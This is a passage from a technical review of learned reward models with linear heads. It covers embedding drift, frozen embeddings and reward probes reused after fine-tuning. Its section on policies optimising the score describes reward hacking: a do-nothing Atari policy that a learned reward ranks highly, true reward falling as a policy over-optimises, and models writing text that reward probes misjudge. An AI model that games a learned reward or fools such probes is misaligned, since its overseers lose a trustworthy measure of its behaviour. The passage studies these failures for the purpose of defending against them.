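Hand-chosen features stay the same while the weights change, but reward-model training often changes the embedding too, and weights that suited the old embedding may not suit the new one. As an extreme example, suppose an embedding's first entry records accuracy, its second records length, and the weights are 1 and 0. If further training swapped the two entries, the same weights would reward length instead of accuracy.

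Retraining the head along with the network avoids this mismatch, but the guarantees no longer apply. Zhu and colleagues analyse a fixed embedding, although they note that InstructGPT's embedding could change during reward training. They leave open how to construct valid error bounds for an embedding that changes slowly.

If the embedding is frozen, the theory for fixed features still applies and the results are easier to reproduce. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared weights on a frozen embedding from ten random starting points, and the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Across different splits of the data into training and test sets, the similarity fell to 0.86. However, a frozen embedding can't acquire a feature it lacks.

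Sometimes fine-tuning changes the embedding so little that a linear head trained on the original still works. Prasad and colleagues trained their reward probes on the original Gemma model, then applied them to the fine-tuned model's internal vectors to choose among corrections. They expected this to work because the fine-tuned model had started from the original one. Choosing the best of 32 corrections improved the results slightly, which suggests that the relevant features remained after fine-tuning.

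### When a policy optimises the score

Abbeel and Ng's learner could do well with poor weights because it stopped once it matched the expert. A language model trained on a learned reward has no such stopping point, so training favours whatever raises w·φ(y), including answers unlike any that people compared. Zhu and colleagues connect their four-option example with Gao and co-authors' (2022) observation that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy optimises a learned reward.

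Brown and colleagues tested this weakness with a policy that does nothing. In Beam Rider it survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps, so even a tiny positive reward per step adds up to a large total. The table compares predictions from the candidate rewards with the actual scores. The "partly trained" policies learned from the true score for a limited time.

| Game and policy | Average prediction | Fifth percentile | Actual score |
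|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing ranks first by average prediction, but the fifth percentile shows it to be extremely risky. In Breakout, the fifth percentile wrongly makes the best policy look far riskier than doing nothing. That policy hit rows of bricks that no demonstration had reached, so the rankings gave little evidence about whether hitting them was good. When a policy does something new, a cautious estimate like the fifth percentile can't distinguish cheating from good play.

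The researchers resolved this by adding one game played by each of these two policies to the ranked demonstrations and sampling the weights again. The good policy's fifth percentile rose to 289.1, and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5.

The learned reward also correctly ranked some demonstrations that were meant to mislead it. In Beam Rider, one demonstrator pretended to play by moving and shooting while trying not to hit any enemies. The average prediction for this game was lower than for a good game or a merely bad one, which matched the order of the actual scores.

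Mild optimisation can be safe as well. Barreto and colleagues used their personalised rewards to choose the best of up to 40 answers, and compared these choices with those made with a shared reward. The user preferred the personalised choice more often as the number of answers increased. But choosing from 40 answers tests a reward much less severely than training a policy to maximise it.

During training, Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on the original model's internal vectors instead of those of the model being trained, so that model can raise its reward only by changing the text it writes, not by changing how it represents a false claim internally. It could still write text that the probes misjudge.
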